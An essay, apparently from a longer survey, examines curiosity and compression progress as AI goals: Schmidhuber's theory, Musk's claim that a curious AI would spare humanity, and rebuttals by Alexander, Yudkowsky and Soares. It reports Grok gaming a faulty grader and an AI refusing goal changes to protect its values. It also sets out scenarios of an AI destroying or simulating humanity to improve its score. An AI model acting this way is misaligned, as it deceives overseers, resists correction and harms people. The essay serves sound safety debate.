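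These explanations fit many familiar facts, such as that a joke is less funny the second time. But they are not very specific. A neat proof also connects things that seemed unrelated, yet people rarely laugh at one. The explanations also don't easily account for why people play their favorite songs hundreds of times. Schmidhuber can reply that a song may recall a first kiss, a kind of pleasure he deliberately leaves out of the theory. He may be right, but unless someone measures the two kinds of pleasure separately, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

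Schmidhuber proposes an experiment in which volunteers would learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they went along. It would test whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest and vanishes once they are perfect. He cites as existing support a 2005 experiment by Baldi and Itti. They measured how much each new observation should change a viewer's beliefs, and found that this explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches did. That result concerns where people look, so it is weak evidence about why they paint.

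### How far Schmidhuber offers this as a goal for powerful AI

*Driven by Compression Progress* treats curiosity mainly as a means to other goals. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally posed problems, and that an agent's total reward can be the sum of an external part and the intrinsic part. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would find out whether curiosity helped. Real agents lack that power, so he thinks designers should build the drive in. He reports that in experiments with his systems, intrinsic rewards sped up the collection of external ones. He also admits that he ignores the possibility that curiosity might do harm and "kill the cat".

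A designer who follows this advice chooses curiosity as a means to some other goal, but the resulting agent pursues compression progress for its own sake. Hunger is similar. It evolved because eating keeps us alive, but most people eat because they are hungry, and many keep eating when it does them no good.

The same paper's appendix does connect the drive to extremely powerful AI. In it, Schmidhuber sets the external reward to zero and asks how an agent could best pursue curiosity alone. One answer is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable world it might be in and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward. No computer could run it. Another is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of its code as soon as it proves that the change serves its goal. He states that this goal could be the curiosity sum. So the maximizer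 that critics worry about appears in his work, but as a mathematical reference point, and he doesn't describe the world it would make.

Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit was called "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity and Creativity", which suggests an explanation more than a proposed goal for AI. Yudkowsky took it as a proposed goal, and objected that an AI could make more compression progress by encrypting data and then revealing the key to itself than by doing science. Both readings are fair, since anyone who builds an agent with this reward gives it this goal, whatever the formula was originally meant to explain.

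Schmidhuber did not claim that the goal would make AI safe. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), an email interview conducted by a user of the forum LessWrong, he wrote, quoting one of his own papers, that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once someone publishes workable code for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many people will give it many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors will define "in hindsight" which values are good.

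If that remark is about what survivors will say, it is probably true, since winners tend to approve of their own values, but it doesn't show that the survivors will be right. One reader of the interview, jimrandomh, agreed with the prediction but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the seemingly obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such code.

Schmidhuber seems to think that curious AIs would be among the survivors. In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those that have it. This supports curiosity as an ability more than as a final goal. An AI that wanted resources, and explored only when that helped it get them, might learn nearly as much and waste less time on useless things.

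In interviews he has also described what would interest such AIs. The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) took its headline from one of them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he said that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the history of our civilization, but will lose interest once they understand them, as anybody does. After that, he said, the most interesting sources of information will be other AIs. This follows from the theory, in which nothing stays interesting after the observer has learned all it can from it.

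In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Jürgen Schmidhuber compared humans to ants, which people mostly ignore and have not wiped out. He said the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. He expects AIs eventually to spread through the galaxy and beyond. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s* talk, he likens this to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and says that humans won't be able to follow. These forecasts don't give a reason to want that outcome.

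### Predicting progress before doing the work

A practical weakness of the original formula is that it rewards the agent only after the agent has done the learning. An AI choosing among a thousand problems needs to know beforehand which are worth working on, and training on all of them to find out would take far too much computation.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it puts in more effort. They think this is closer to ordinary speech, in which we call something interesting because we feel there is more to discover in it. Suppose the agent has already compressed its history into some form B and then meets a new object o. They ask how much further the two together, written Bo, can be compressed. If o is random, it only adds its own length. If o has a pattern of its own, the agent saves some bits on o alone. The most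 interesting objects also make the agent's older experience simpler, as the law of gravity did for both falling apples and the orbits of planets.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber take a string x and find the length of the shortest program that can print it within r steps. As r increases, this length drops whenever the extra time allows a shorter program, and otherwise stays level. For the first million binary digits of pi, the length starts at about a million bits, because with little time the best method is to copy the digits out. It falls to around 1,500 bits or fewer once there is time to calculate them. They call these drops "aha!" moments, and the distance from the last drop to the present the stagnation length.

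Their main theorem is that, for someone who has seen the curve only up to the present, the chance of any further drop is roughly 2^(−s), where s is the stagnation length. This is about one in a thousand at s = 10 and one in a million at s = 20. The expected number of bits still to be saved falls in the same way.

The formula holds only up to a factor that can grow like a power of the string's length, so it is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with the logarithm of that length, which is about 20 for a million bits. Stagnation is measured in bits rather than seconds or computing steps, on a scale set by the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any computable one, so the theorem mostly concerns running times that no physical machine could reach.

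The answer also depends on how likely the agent is to meet each object. A prior assigns these probabilities beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. The table applies their formulas to an agent whose best description so far is 1,000 bits long and whose search has reached 800 on the busy beaver scale.

| Prior | What the monkey types | Chance of another drop | Bits saved if one comes |
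|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The object itself | Very small | About 2 |
| Algorithmic | A program that prints the object | About 199 times as large as under the length prior | About 100 |
| Speed | A time limit and then a program | Practically zero | About 100 |

The expected saving is therefore almost 10,000 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior (199 × 50), because random typing is much more likely to produce a short program than a long string. Objects with hidden simple explanations are thus far more common in a world where programs produce them. The speed prior has the opposite effect, because it makes slow programs so improbable that any shorter description would probably have been found already. An agent that believes its world is lawful has good reason to search longer for an explanation than one that expects accidents.

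Under the length and algorithmic priors, a problem's promise depends mostly on how recent its last breakthrough was, and hardly at all on the size of that breakthrough or the number of earlier ones. A problem that yielded 5,000 bits long ago and nothing since is less promising than one that yielded 50 bits just now. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that this conflicts with many existing methods, which mainly use the size of the latest progress.

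### Tests on three small computing systems

Since the theorem applies to impossible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested feasible ones. They used three very simple systems, each capable in principle of any computation, and ran every program up to a certain size for up to 100,000 steps.

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Reads the first symbol of a word, deletes the first two, and adds new ones at the end according to a rule | About 120 million |
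| Rule 110 | Updates a row of cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbors' | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language, here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs, some short and slow, others long and fast. Herrmann and Schmidhuber used these programs to draw the curve for each output and see how much progress remained at every point. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last drop grew, and it was largest under the algorithmic prior. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, particularly for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly and the prior therefore favors fast ones less.

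This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on extremely long running times or on one particular kind of computer. But the Brainfuck programs had at most 11 instructions and the Rule 110 programs at most 25 bits, so a "breakthrough" saved only a few symbols. Nobody has yet shown that the same curve describes a scientist's progress, or an AI's, on a hard problem.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that parts of the real world behave differently. They do not expect a long, steady run of discoveries to end abruptly, and they describe living things and the weather as an almost endless supply of regularities, each of which reveals new puzzles. The Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed geometric figure, seems to be similar, though like Leibniz's ideal world it follows from a very short rule. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) advocate that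 engineers build artificial environments with this property for AIs to learn from.

### The charge that the theory ignores content

Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves raise the objection that a curve of bits against effort doesn't show what the bits describe. An agent could recognize a task as promising because it looks like physics, language or a chain of causes, which are usually worth studying, so why should it look only at the shape of the curve?

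They answer that taking account of content amounts to choosing a prior. An agent that knows nothing about a field can forecast its progress only from the curve. With experience, it learns which kinds of object tend to allow more progress. It will probably stop making progress early on a record full of random noise, but it may keep finding structure in a mathematical proof, step by step. Knowledge of the content then improves the forecast without changing the theory.

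This reply works if the objection is about forecasting. But many people who make the objection mean that some discoveries are worth more than others, however many bits they save. Suppose an AI that maximizes compression progress must choose between data on how tumors grow and the results of an invented dice game with hidden rules, and expects each to save 7,200 bits for the same effort. A better prior might correct one of those estimates. If both are right, the AI has no reason to prefer the tumor data.

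## The argument that a curious AI would keep humanity because it is interesting

Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to lose interest in us once they understand us. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, hopes instead that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to get rid of. If so, curiosity would be worth building into an AI even if its only benefit were that humanity survived.

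### Musk's argument

When Musk launched xAI, he said it should build a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI. He expected such an AI to favor humanity, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI that learns what is good learns what is bad too, so a small error could turn it into the opposite of what its makers wanted. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and replied to these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

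Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, Patel's *Elon Musk*, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI whose goal is to understand the universe must be curious about everything in it, including where humanity is going.
2. Humanity is more interesting than rocks.
3. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells.
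4. It would lose the information associated with humanity, including how humanity would have developed.
5. So the AI would want to see humanity continue and prosper.

Musk added that an AI must exist to understand the universe, so it would also want more intelligence, of more kinds, to survive for longer. He often says something similar about people. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that expanding the "scope and scale of consciousness" helps us understand reality. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post (2025), he said that a large group of people can build a spaceship, but bacteria or one person alone can't.

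Musk relies on the AI's values because he doesn't think people could control an AI far smarter than they are. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report that Musk told employees of Cursor, a company that SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He also doesn't present the argument as a proof, telling Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and allowing that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might not stick to its mission.

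SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. According to Open's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Files for Historic IPO, Reveals Massive AI Spending*, SpaceX's investor prospectus includes "to understand the true nature of the universe" in the company's mission and promises a "truth-seeking" AI. The quoted lines don't mention human survival, which Musk has linked to these goals in interviews.

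He was still making this argument in October 2026, when he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to support humanity and see what it eventually becomes. But in the same conversation he said that a superintelligence would probably not care about us, and compared us to chimpanzees in the jungle, which people mostly leave alone. 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* gives the conversation in Chinese.

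On a podcast released on December 1, 2026, Musk praised a different goal, which he had heard at a conference on AI safety years before. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports, in Chinese, that the goal was to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. That goal would need a definition of freedom, and it could also be maximized in unforeseen ways. But it mentions people directly, so it doesn't depend on an AI finding them interesting.

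### Understanding may be easier in a simpler universe

The argument assumes that a very capable AI would be curious. Whether it would be is a separate question, about how closely curiosity is tied to human nature. Patel told Musk that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed like three "distinct vectors". Musk replied that they belong together, because understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness.

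In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Musk expects AIs to have two goals, that humans understand the universe and that some mind does, when the goal has to be one or the other. If it is that humans do, as SpaceX has sometimes described Grok's mission, the AI needs us whether or not we are interesting. If any mind will do, the AI doesn't need us. He adds that an AI could then most easily answer the question of where humanity is going if humanity were going nowhere.

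Alexander gives a more extreme example. An AI might seem curious throughout its training, finding Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, while its actual goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it could be sure of knowing every fact about what was left.

Whether a curious AI would keep humanity depends on how its score is calculated. Suppose it has answered 900 of 1,000 questions about the solar system, and the other 100 are all about what people will do next. If its score is the share of questions it has answered, it can go from 90% to 100% by removing the people. This is the dark room problem on a larger scale, since the AI improves its score by making the world easier to predict. If its score is the number of answers it has found, removing people gains it nothing and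 ends the supply of new questions.

Musk could therefore ask for an AI that wants to keep learning, but it would have no further use for a subject it had already learned. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and that once they knew, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

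Unlike rats, people keep inventing things, so an AI that knew everything about the people of 2026 might still have a good deal to learn from those of 2526. It is hard to say how much, because Musk also expects machines to be a million times as intelligent as people, and such an AI might find our inventions quite predictable.

### Compared with what?

Humanity is probably more interesting than rocks to almost any curious observer, because people are harder to predict and behave in more complex ways. But a maximizer can also compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter. Patel made this point to Musk, saying that we are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into".

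Musk replied that an AI needs "not just scale, but also scope". He said that most of what colonizes the galaxy will be robots, but that many copies of the same robot aren't very interesting, so eliminating humanity for slightly more of them would make no sense. He is right about copies, since extra copies of a robot, like extra copies of a forest, add almost nothing to description length.

But the AI would not have to make identical robots. Patel suggested that it could make a million different kinds, and Mowshowitz asks why an AI that wants variety would not make its AIs different from each other. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader point in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a superintelligence might well build other minds to study, but that for almost any set of values the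 most fascinating ones would not be human. Alexander wonders whether the AI might start to find intelligent lizard-people more interesting after a thousand years of studying human happiness.

Musk's argument doesn't require humans to be the most interesting thing possible. An AI that valued variety could keep humans alongside a million kinds of robots, since the galaxy has plenty of room. Patel conceded that on this view the AI might leave us on Earth and give the robots their own star systems. Rarity could be a reason to keep us, just as a museum with a million beetles would keep its only dodo. But the museum's dodo is dead, so an AI's interest in humans might not require keeping us alive.

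### Keeping the information without the people

Most of Alexander's reply is about what a curious AI might do to people it did find interesting. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result.

Musk has spoken of an age of plenty, but Alexander sees no reason why curiosity would lead an AI to provide one. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might find both interesting, and make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.

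Keeping society intact would also be an inefficient way to study people. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in any situation it liked. Crude simulations might be enough, like the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Alexander doesn't know whether people in a detailed simulation would be conscious, and doubts that the AI would care.

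The AI might also be interested in the wrong part of us. If our fingerprints were the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, and our cooking just a simple result of how our taste buds work, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. Alexander predicts that it would scan everybody, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, run simulations until it understood intelligent life in general, and then take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

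Yudkowsky and Soares similarly conclude that an AI that wanted to preserve its history might keep our brains in amber, store a digital record of how our atoms used to be arranged, or occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. Even if it considered something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, they think the result would probably be horrible. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that "happy, healthy, free humans" are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

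These scenarios could happen, but describing them doesn't show how likely they are. An AI might also have a reason to leave some people alone. A biologist who wants to know how gorillas live in the wild has to watch them there, and an AI that wanted to know how free people behave might have to keep some people free, though it could still keep others in tanks.

Musk compared humanity's situation to that of chimpanzees, telling Patel that people could exterminate them but have set up protected zones instead. Patel had already remarked that people, in trying to understand the universe, are not expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Chimpanzees are endangered, and for decades laboratories infected some of them with human diseases out of sincere scientific interest. Many of the people who set up reserves and campaigned against those experiments did so because they cared about chimpanzees. Curiosity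 was present in both the laboratories and the reserves, so it can't explain why chimpanzees were harmed in one and protected in the other.

### How cheap it would be to spare the Earth

Musk's claim about resources is the strongest part of his argument. He told Patel that the Earth receives only "about half a billionth of the Sun's energy", and simple geometry confirms it. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so by the time it has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disk with an area of πr². Its share is therefore

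πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, this fraction is 4.5 × 10^(−10), or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that collected all the other sunlight and left ours alone would give up 14 milliseconds' worth of the Sun's output each year, or about five and a half months' worth over a billion years.

An AI would gain even less from using people themselves as raw material. All of us together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than the steel the world produces in three months, and we are mostly water.

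Sparing the Earth could be a bigger sacrifice if the AI is short of something other than sunlight. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that needed rock and metal to build its solar collectors would give up a great deal by sparing it. The sacrifice would also be bigger early on, when all the AI's factories were on Earth. Musk estimates that launches from Earth could put about a terawatt of AI into space per year, and that factories on the Moon could manage about a thousand times as much. An AI in a hurry might not want to leave the Earth alone until it had built factories on the Moon.

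Still, suppose that sunlight is the only resource that matters, and that letting us keep the Earth would reduce the AI's supply by half a billionth. An AI that cared about people even slightly would then have an excellent reason to do so, since the loss would be like giving up about 45 cents of a $1 billion fortune. But an AI that wants only what is interesting has no such reason to be generous. It will ask what else it could do with that sunlight, however little there is.

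An AI could use the sunlight that reaches Earth to simulate many people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If simulating one took a thousand times as much power, or 20 kilowatts, simulating 8 billion people would take 160 terawatts. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, enough to power roughly 1,000 simulated populations of that size, each with a different history.

| What the AI does with the Earth's sunlight | What it gets to observe |
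|---|---|
| Builds more copies of a robot that it already has | Almost nothing new |
| Leaves people alone | One human history, as it happens |
| Experiments on people | One human history, arranged to be as informative as possible |
| Simulates people | About 1,000 human histories |

Musk's argument about resources shows that leaving people alone is better than making more copies of a robot, but it doesn't cover the other two uses of those resources. If the AI wants to know how societies work in general, it would probably learn more from 1,000 simulated histories than from one real one, even if the simulations were only roughly accurate.

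A defender of Musk could answer that an AI with the rest of the Sun's output would already have trillions of simulated histories, so another thousand would add almost nothing, whereas there is only one real history. This is a good reply if the AI particularly wants to know how the real humanity turns out. An AI that simply wants to understand the universe may not share that wish, since it can decide what the real history of Earth will be and might prefer to watch something else. To make sure it kept us, its designers would have to give it a special interest in actual, living people, which would be much closer to concern for humanity than to curiosity.

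### Curiosity or orders

Alexander also thinks that nobody could build a maximally curious AI, even if it were a good idea. Companies shape their AIs largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behavior and punishes other behavior. Many different goals produce the rewarded behavior, so a developer can't be sure which one the AI has acquired. For example, an AI might be curious about people who exist but not about people who don't. It would pass every test, but might then forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters.

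Musk has since described an episode in Grok's training that supports this. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), he told a gathering of Tesla owners in October 2026 that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong, and that Grok then searched for whatever answer would pass. He compared its reasoning to that of a person answering with a gun to their head. Training of this kind rewards an AI for satisfying the grader, which is only a proxy for finding the truth. An AI with a mission to understand the universe could therefore still learn to guess which answers the grader will accept.

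In the February interview, Musk proposed dealing with this kind of problem by testing AIs against reality, since nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to us. He pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, but this did not make them safe people to put in charge. Musk also wants better tools for tracing an AI's mistakes to their source, which would help with any goal, not only curiosity.

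Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders, for several reasons:

- Companies can use such an AI now, for ordinary work, and correct their mistakes before it becomes very powerful.
- They could later ask it to help make its successors safe, whereas a curious AI might find insects more interesting.
- If Musk's AI followed orders, he could order it to be curious, and if it started dissecting people he could tell it to stop. If he made it curious from the beginning, he could not take that back.

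He expects the orders to come from many people with different aims, much as they do today, and thinks this is safer than choosing now a single goal for the whole future.

Musk would presumably say that a superintelligence won't take orders from anybody. If that is right, the last of those reasons fails, though an obedient AI might still be useful on the way to superintelligence. Alexander is also less worried than Musk that an AI trained to be good will flip into its opposite. He notes that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and that he had never seen it start praising Hitler as a result. If the danger were real, curiosity would not remove it, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

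He does share Musk's unease about building one group's morality into an AI. He imagines that in the distant future an AI might instead follow the idea of morality found in human literature, as people would understand it if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He would not start with that goal either, because he thinks researchers first need to learn how to give an AI any goal reliably.

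Musk replies to most of these objections that trying is better than not trying. That is true if the alternative is a superintelligence with no particular goal, or a worse one. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety advocate Rob Bensinger, who rejects the premise that our only chance is for an AI to decide we are worth bringing along. He says governments could still agree to ban developing superintelligence, and people can press them to do it by calling their representatives and writing to newspapers.

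## The view that human interest and boredom are too particular for a simple rule

Musk's argument works only if a very capable AI would be curious in something like the way people are. Many people assume this, since nobody learns much without exploring, and they also expect the AI to get bored with pointless work. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think that almost any capable AI would explore when exploring was useful, but that enjoying discovery and hating repetition are peculiarities of human minds, which an AI could easily lack. They also think a future without these traits would be hardly worth having.

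### Which repetitions bore us

Yudkowsky once picked sympathy, consciousness and boredom as the three human qualities most important for a good future to keep. By boredom he means our wish not to do the same thing over and over, which is quite selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, though we do it about 20,000 times a day. But playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever would be awful, even if the pixels were a slightly different color each time.

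He suggests that, roughly speaking, we should look for novelty at a middle level and put up with repetition above and below it.

| Level | Examples | Should repetition bore us? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Breathing, cell division | No, because we can't avoid it and everything else depends on it |
| Middle | Games, stories, projects | Yes, once there is nothing left to learn |
| High | Thinking, valuing other people | No, because it leaves room for endless variety |

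In *fun theory*, Yudkowsky makes the point about the low level by asking whether your visual cortex gets bored with processing images. For the high level, he imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game new until it learns to watch its own code and sees the same routine sorting the same kind of list at every move. A person who got bored at that level might tire of changing their beliefs to fit the evidence and decide to believe everything they read on an internet forum instead.

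Some readers objected that plenty of people happily do the same things for decades. Yudkowsky asked whether those people also eat the same food every day and see the same film on every trip to the cinema. He is probably right that most lives look more repetitive from a distance than they are. But people do differ in how much novelty they want. One reader pointed out that some players will race in *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others want a new *Final Fantasy*.

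Boredom depends on what a mind counts as the same thing. Aliens who saw a new shade of color as a new experience could play one video game level forever in different shades, and their civilization would look very dull to us. Aliens with stricter standards than ours might watch one person for one day and see no reason to watch anyone else. Telling an AI to avoid repetition doesn't specify which standard to use, so its designer would have to choose one.

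### Novelty that teaches something

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. Peer's program gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has spent 67 years studying the brain, written over 300 comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. He now makes table legs, has made 162,329 of them and finds the work deeply satisfying.

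Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He could imagine carving one table leg if there was something to learn from it, but Peer's latest leg has taught him nothing new. Yudkowsky doesn't count Peer's enjoyment in the carving's favor, because a mind that can edit itself could enjoy anything, including tic-tac-toe.

Learning something uses up the fun of discovering it. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others alone. A second cube is less exciting, and even a bigger cube teaches few new ideas that general. Yudkowsky hopes that minds will keep growing and find new problems within their reach, just as people can enjoy a Rubik's Cube that means nothing to a chimpanzee. Otherwise they might be left with discoveries like 845 × 109 = 92,105, which are new but hardly ever worth knowing. Learning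 every product of two three-digit numbers, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take more than two years.

So far, this is close to Schmidhuber's theory. He wants an agent to look for regularities that are "previously unknown, but learnable", and anyone who can multiply already knows the regularity behind all those products. But as with the tumor data and the dice game, interest can't depend only on the number of bits saved. It also depends on who is learning. A father whose daughter is deaf would care far more about a sign language than about an invented code that saved just as many bits.

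A reader of *Complex Novelty* made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, doubting that solving one more irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making one more table leg. Yudkowsky does say that the essay covers only one dimension of fun, the supply of novelty, and that Peer is doing more than one thing wrong. He gives no formula for which lessons matter, which fits his view that no short formula exists but makes that view harder to test.

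### One good moment, repeated

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has almost all of our values but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. The experience might be wonderful enough that a person who had it once would remember it all their life, and the only problem is that nothing else ever happens.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nearly all human theories of ethics also favor copies of the happiest person over a variety of people, because they accept two principles. One is that a change is good if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The other is that only levels of well-being matter, not who has them. Suppose the same resources could support either three different people, with well-being of 80, 90 and 100, or three copies of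 the happiest one. Since it doesn't matter who is who, we can compare 80 with 100, 90 with 100, and 100 with 100. The copies are therefore better, and the same reasoning applies to a billion people.

MacAskill thinks the theories are wrong and proposes one in which each further copy of a life adds less value. In this theory, changing the shade of an object in the background would not prevent the loss, because lives that are almost indistinguishable lose value in the same way as exact copies. MacAskill therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about the pixels. Some of MacAskill's readers think the uniform world would be best, so they don't see the repeated moment as an objection to a simple goal.

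### Learning without curiosity

Perhaps an AI would have to become curious in order to learn. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that curiosity is one way of doing a job that other methods can do as well. The useful part of the job is finding out things that help you get what you want. A calculation can identify these without any feeling of interest. The value of a piece of information is

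(average result if you learn it before choosing) − (average result if you choose now)

Their example of an agent with alien tastes is an AI that wants as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Suppose it can mine only one of two sites. Site A has enough titanium for 100 million cubes. Site B has a 30% chance of holding enough for 200 million, and otherwise holds enough for only 20 million. A survey would reveal how much Site B holds.

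| Plan | If B is rich (30%) | If B is poor (70%) | Average, in millions of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mine B | 200 | 20 | 74 |
| Survey B, then mine the better site | 200 | 100 | 130 |

Without a survey, the AI would mine A and get 100 million cubes. The survey's information is therefore worth 130 − 100 = 30 million cubes, and the AI should do the survey if it uses fewer cubes than that. If the chance that B is rich were only 2%, the information would be worth 2 million cubes. If B could never yield more than A, the information would be worth nothing, even if B were full of fossils from an unknown branch of life.

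People sometimes investigate an odd patch of ground with no idea what the benefit could be, and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our sense of which oddities deserve a look comes from experience, in this case our ancestors' experience. An AI could also learn from experience which oddities to check, without needing curiosity. If one odd patch in a thousand hid enough titanium for 5 million cubes, checking a patch would be worthwhile whenever it used less than 5,000 cubes' worth of resources.

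They also doubt that human curiosity, which evolved long before science, is particularly good at leading people to true explanations. For a long time people were satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students today are bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

Soares separates three things that people tend to run together in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*:

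- curiosity as fun, which we care about for its own sake;
- curiosity as a drive, which evolution gave us because it made our ancestors behave usefully;
- curiosity as useful behavior, such as noticing surprises and working on them until they make sense.

He thinks a capable AI will probably need the useful behavior, but it doesn't follow that the AI will have the drive or care about discovery for its own sake. In the same way, an AI that wants to fetch coffee has to avoid getting run over by a truck, but it doesn't have to be afraid of death.

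One commenter on the essay argues that even play depends on circumstances. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could start with those skills and learn from everything that other robot cats had done.

Another commenter expects AIs to develop curiosity drives by default. The commenter argues that a superintelligence could work out when to explore, but a system still in training can't, and a drive to learn would help it get that far. This objection is serious because engineers do train AIs step by step, and Schmidhuber's systems reached their other goals faster with such a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. But they think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might later replace it with calculating when to explore, which is more efficient and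 wouldn't distract the AI with useless puzzles.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering an AI that wants to make cubes a change that would make it happy. The AI correctly predicts that it would be glad afterwards and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it refuses. They think it would refuse curiosity for the same reason, seeing it as a person might see a pill that made them delighted whenever they opened a car door.

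The same reasoning would protect curiosity in an AI that already had it as a final goal. That AI would refuse to become a cube maker because it would foresee making fewer discoveries. It might use the calculation to decide where to look, but it would still want to find things out. So curiosity acquired in training would probably survive if the AI valued discovery itself, but might not if the curiosity was only a habit.

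### The cheesecake problem

An AI that treats learning purely as a means to an end has to decide when to stop learning. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off, which Zhou and Bornstein (2024) define as a choice between a familiar option of known value and an unfamiliar one of unknown or uncertain value. In the textbook version, many levers give different rewards, and there isn't enough time to pull them all. A good plan is to try some and then keep pulling the best of those.

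Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't calculate the perfect recipe beforehand, so it has to experiment. It might spend a million years turning an entire galaxy into cheesecakes, never trying the same one twice, until further improvements were negligible. Then it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best one and eat those until the end of time.

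A small model shows why this is sensible. Suppose the AI can eat a million cheesecakes, the tastiness of each new recipe is a random number between 0 and 1, and its goal is the highest total tastiness. If it tries n recipes, it can expect a total of n/2 from them. The best of n random numbers is on average n/(n + 1), so eating only that recipe from then on adds (1,000,000 − n) × n/(n + 1).

| Recipes tried before settling on one | Expected total |
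|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 990,050 |
| 1,413 | 998,587 |
| 10,000 | 994,901 |
| 1,000,000 (never repeats) | 500,000 |

Under the best of these plans, the AI eats 99.86% of its cheesecakes after it has stopped trying new recipes. The ideal number of trials grows only with the square root of the number of cheesecakes, so a longer future is more repetitive. With a trillion cheesecakes, the AI would try about 1.4 million recipes, or roughly one for every 700,000 cheesecakes.

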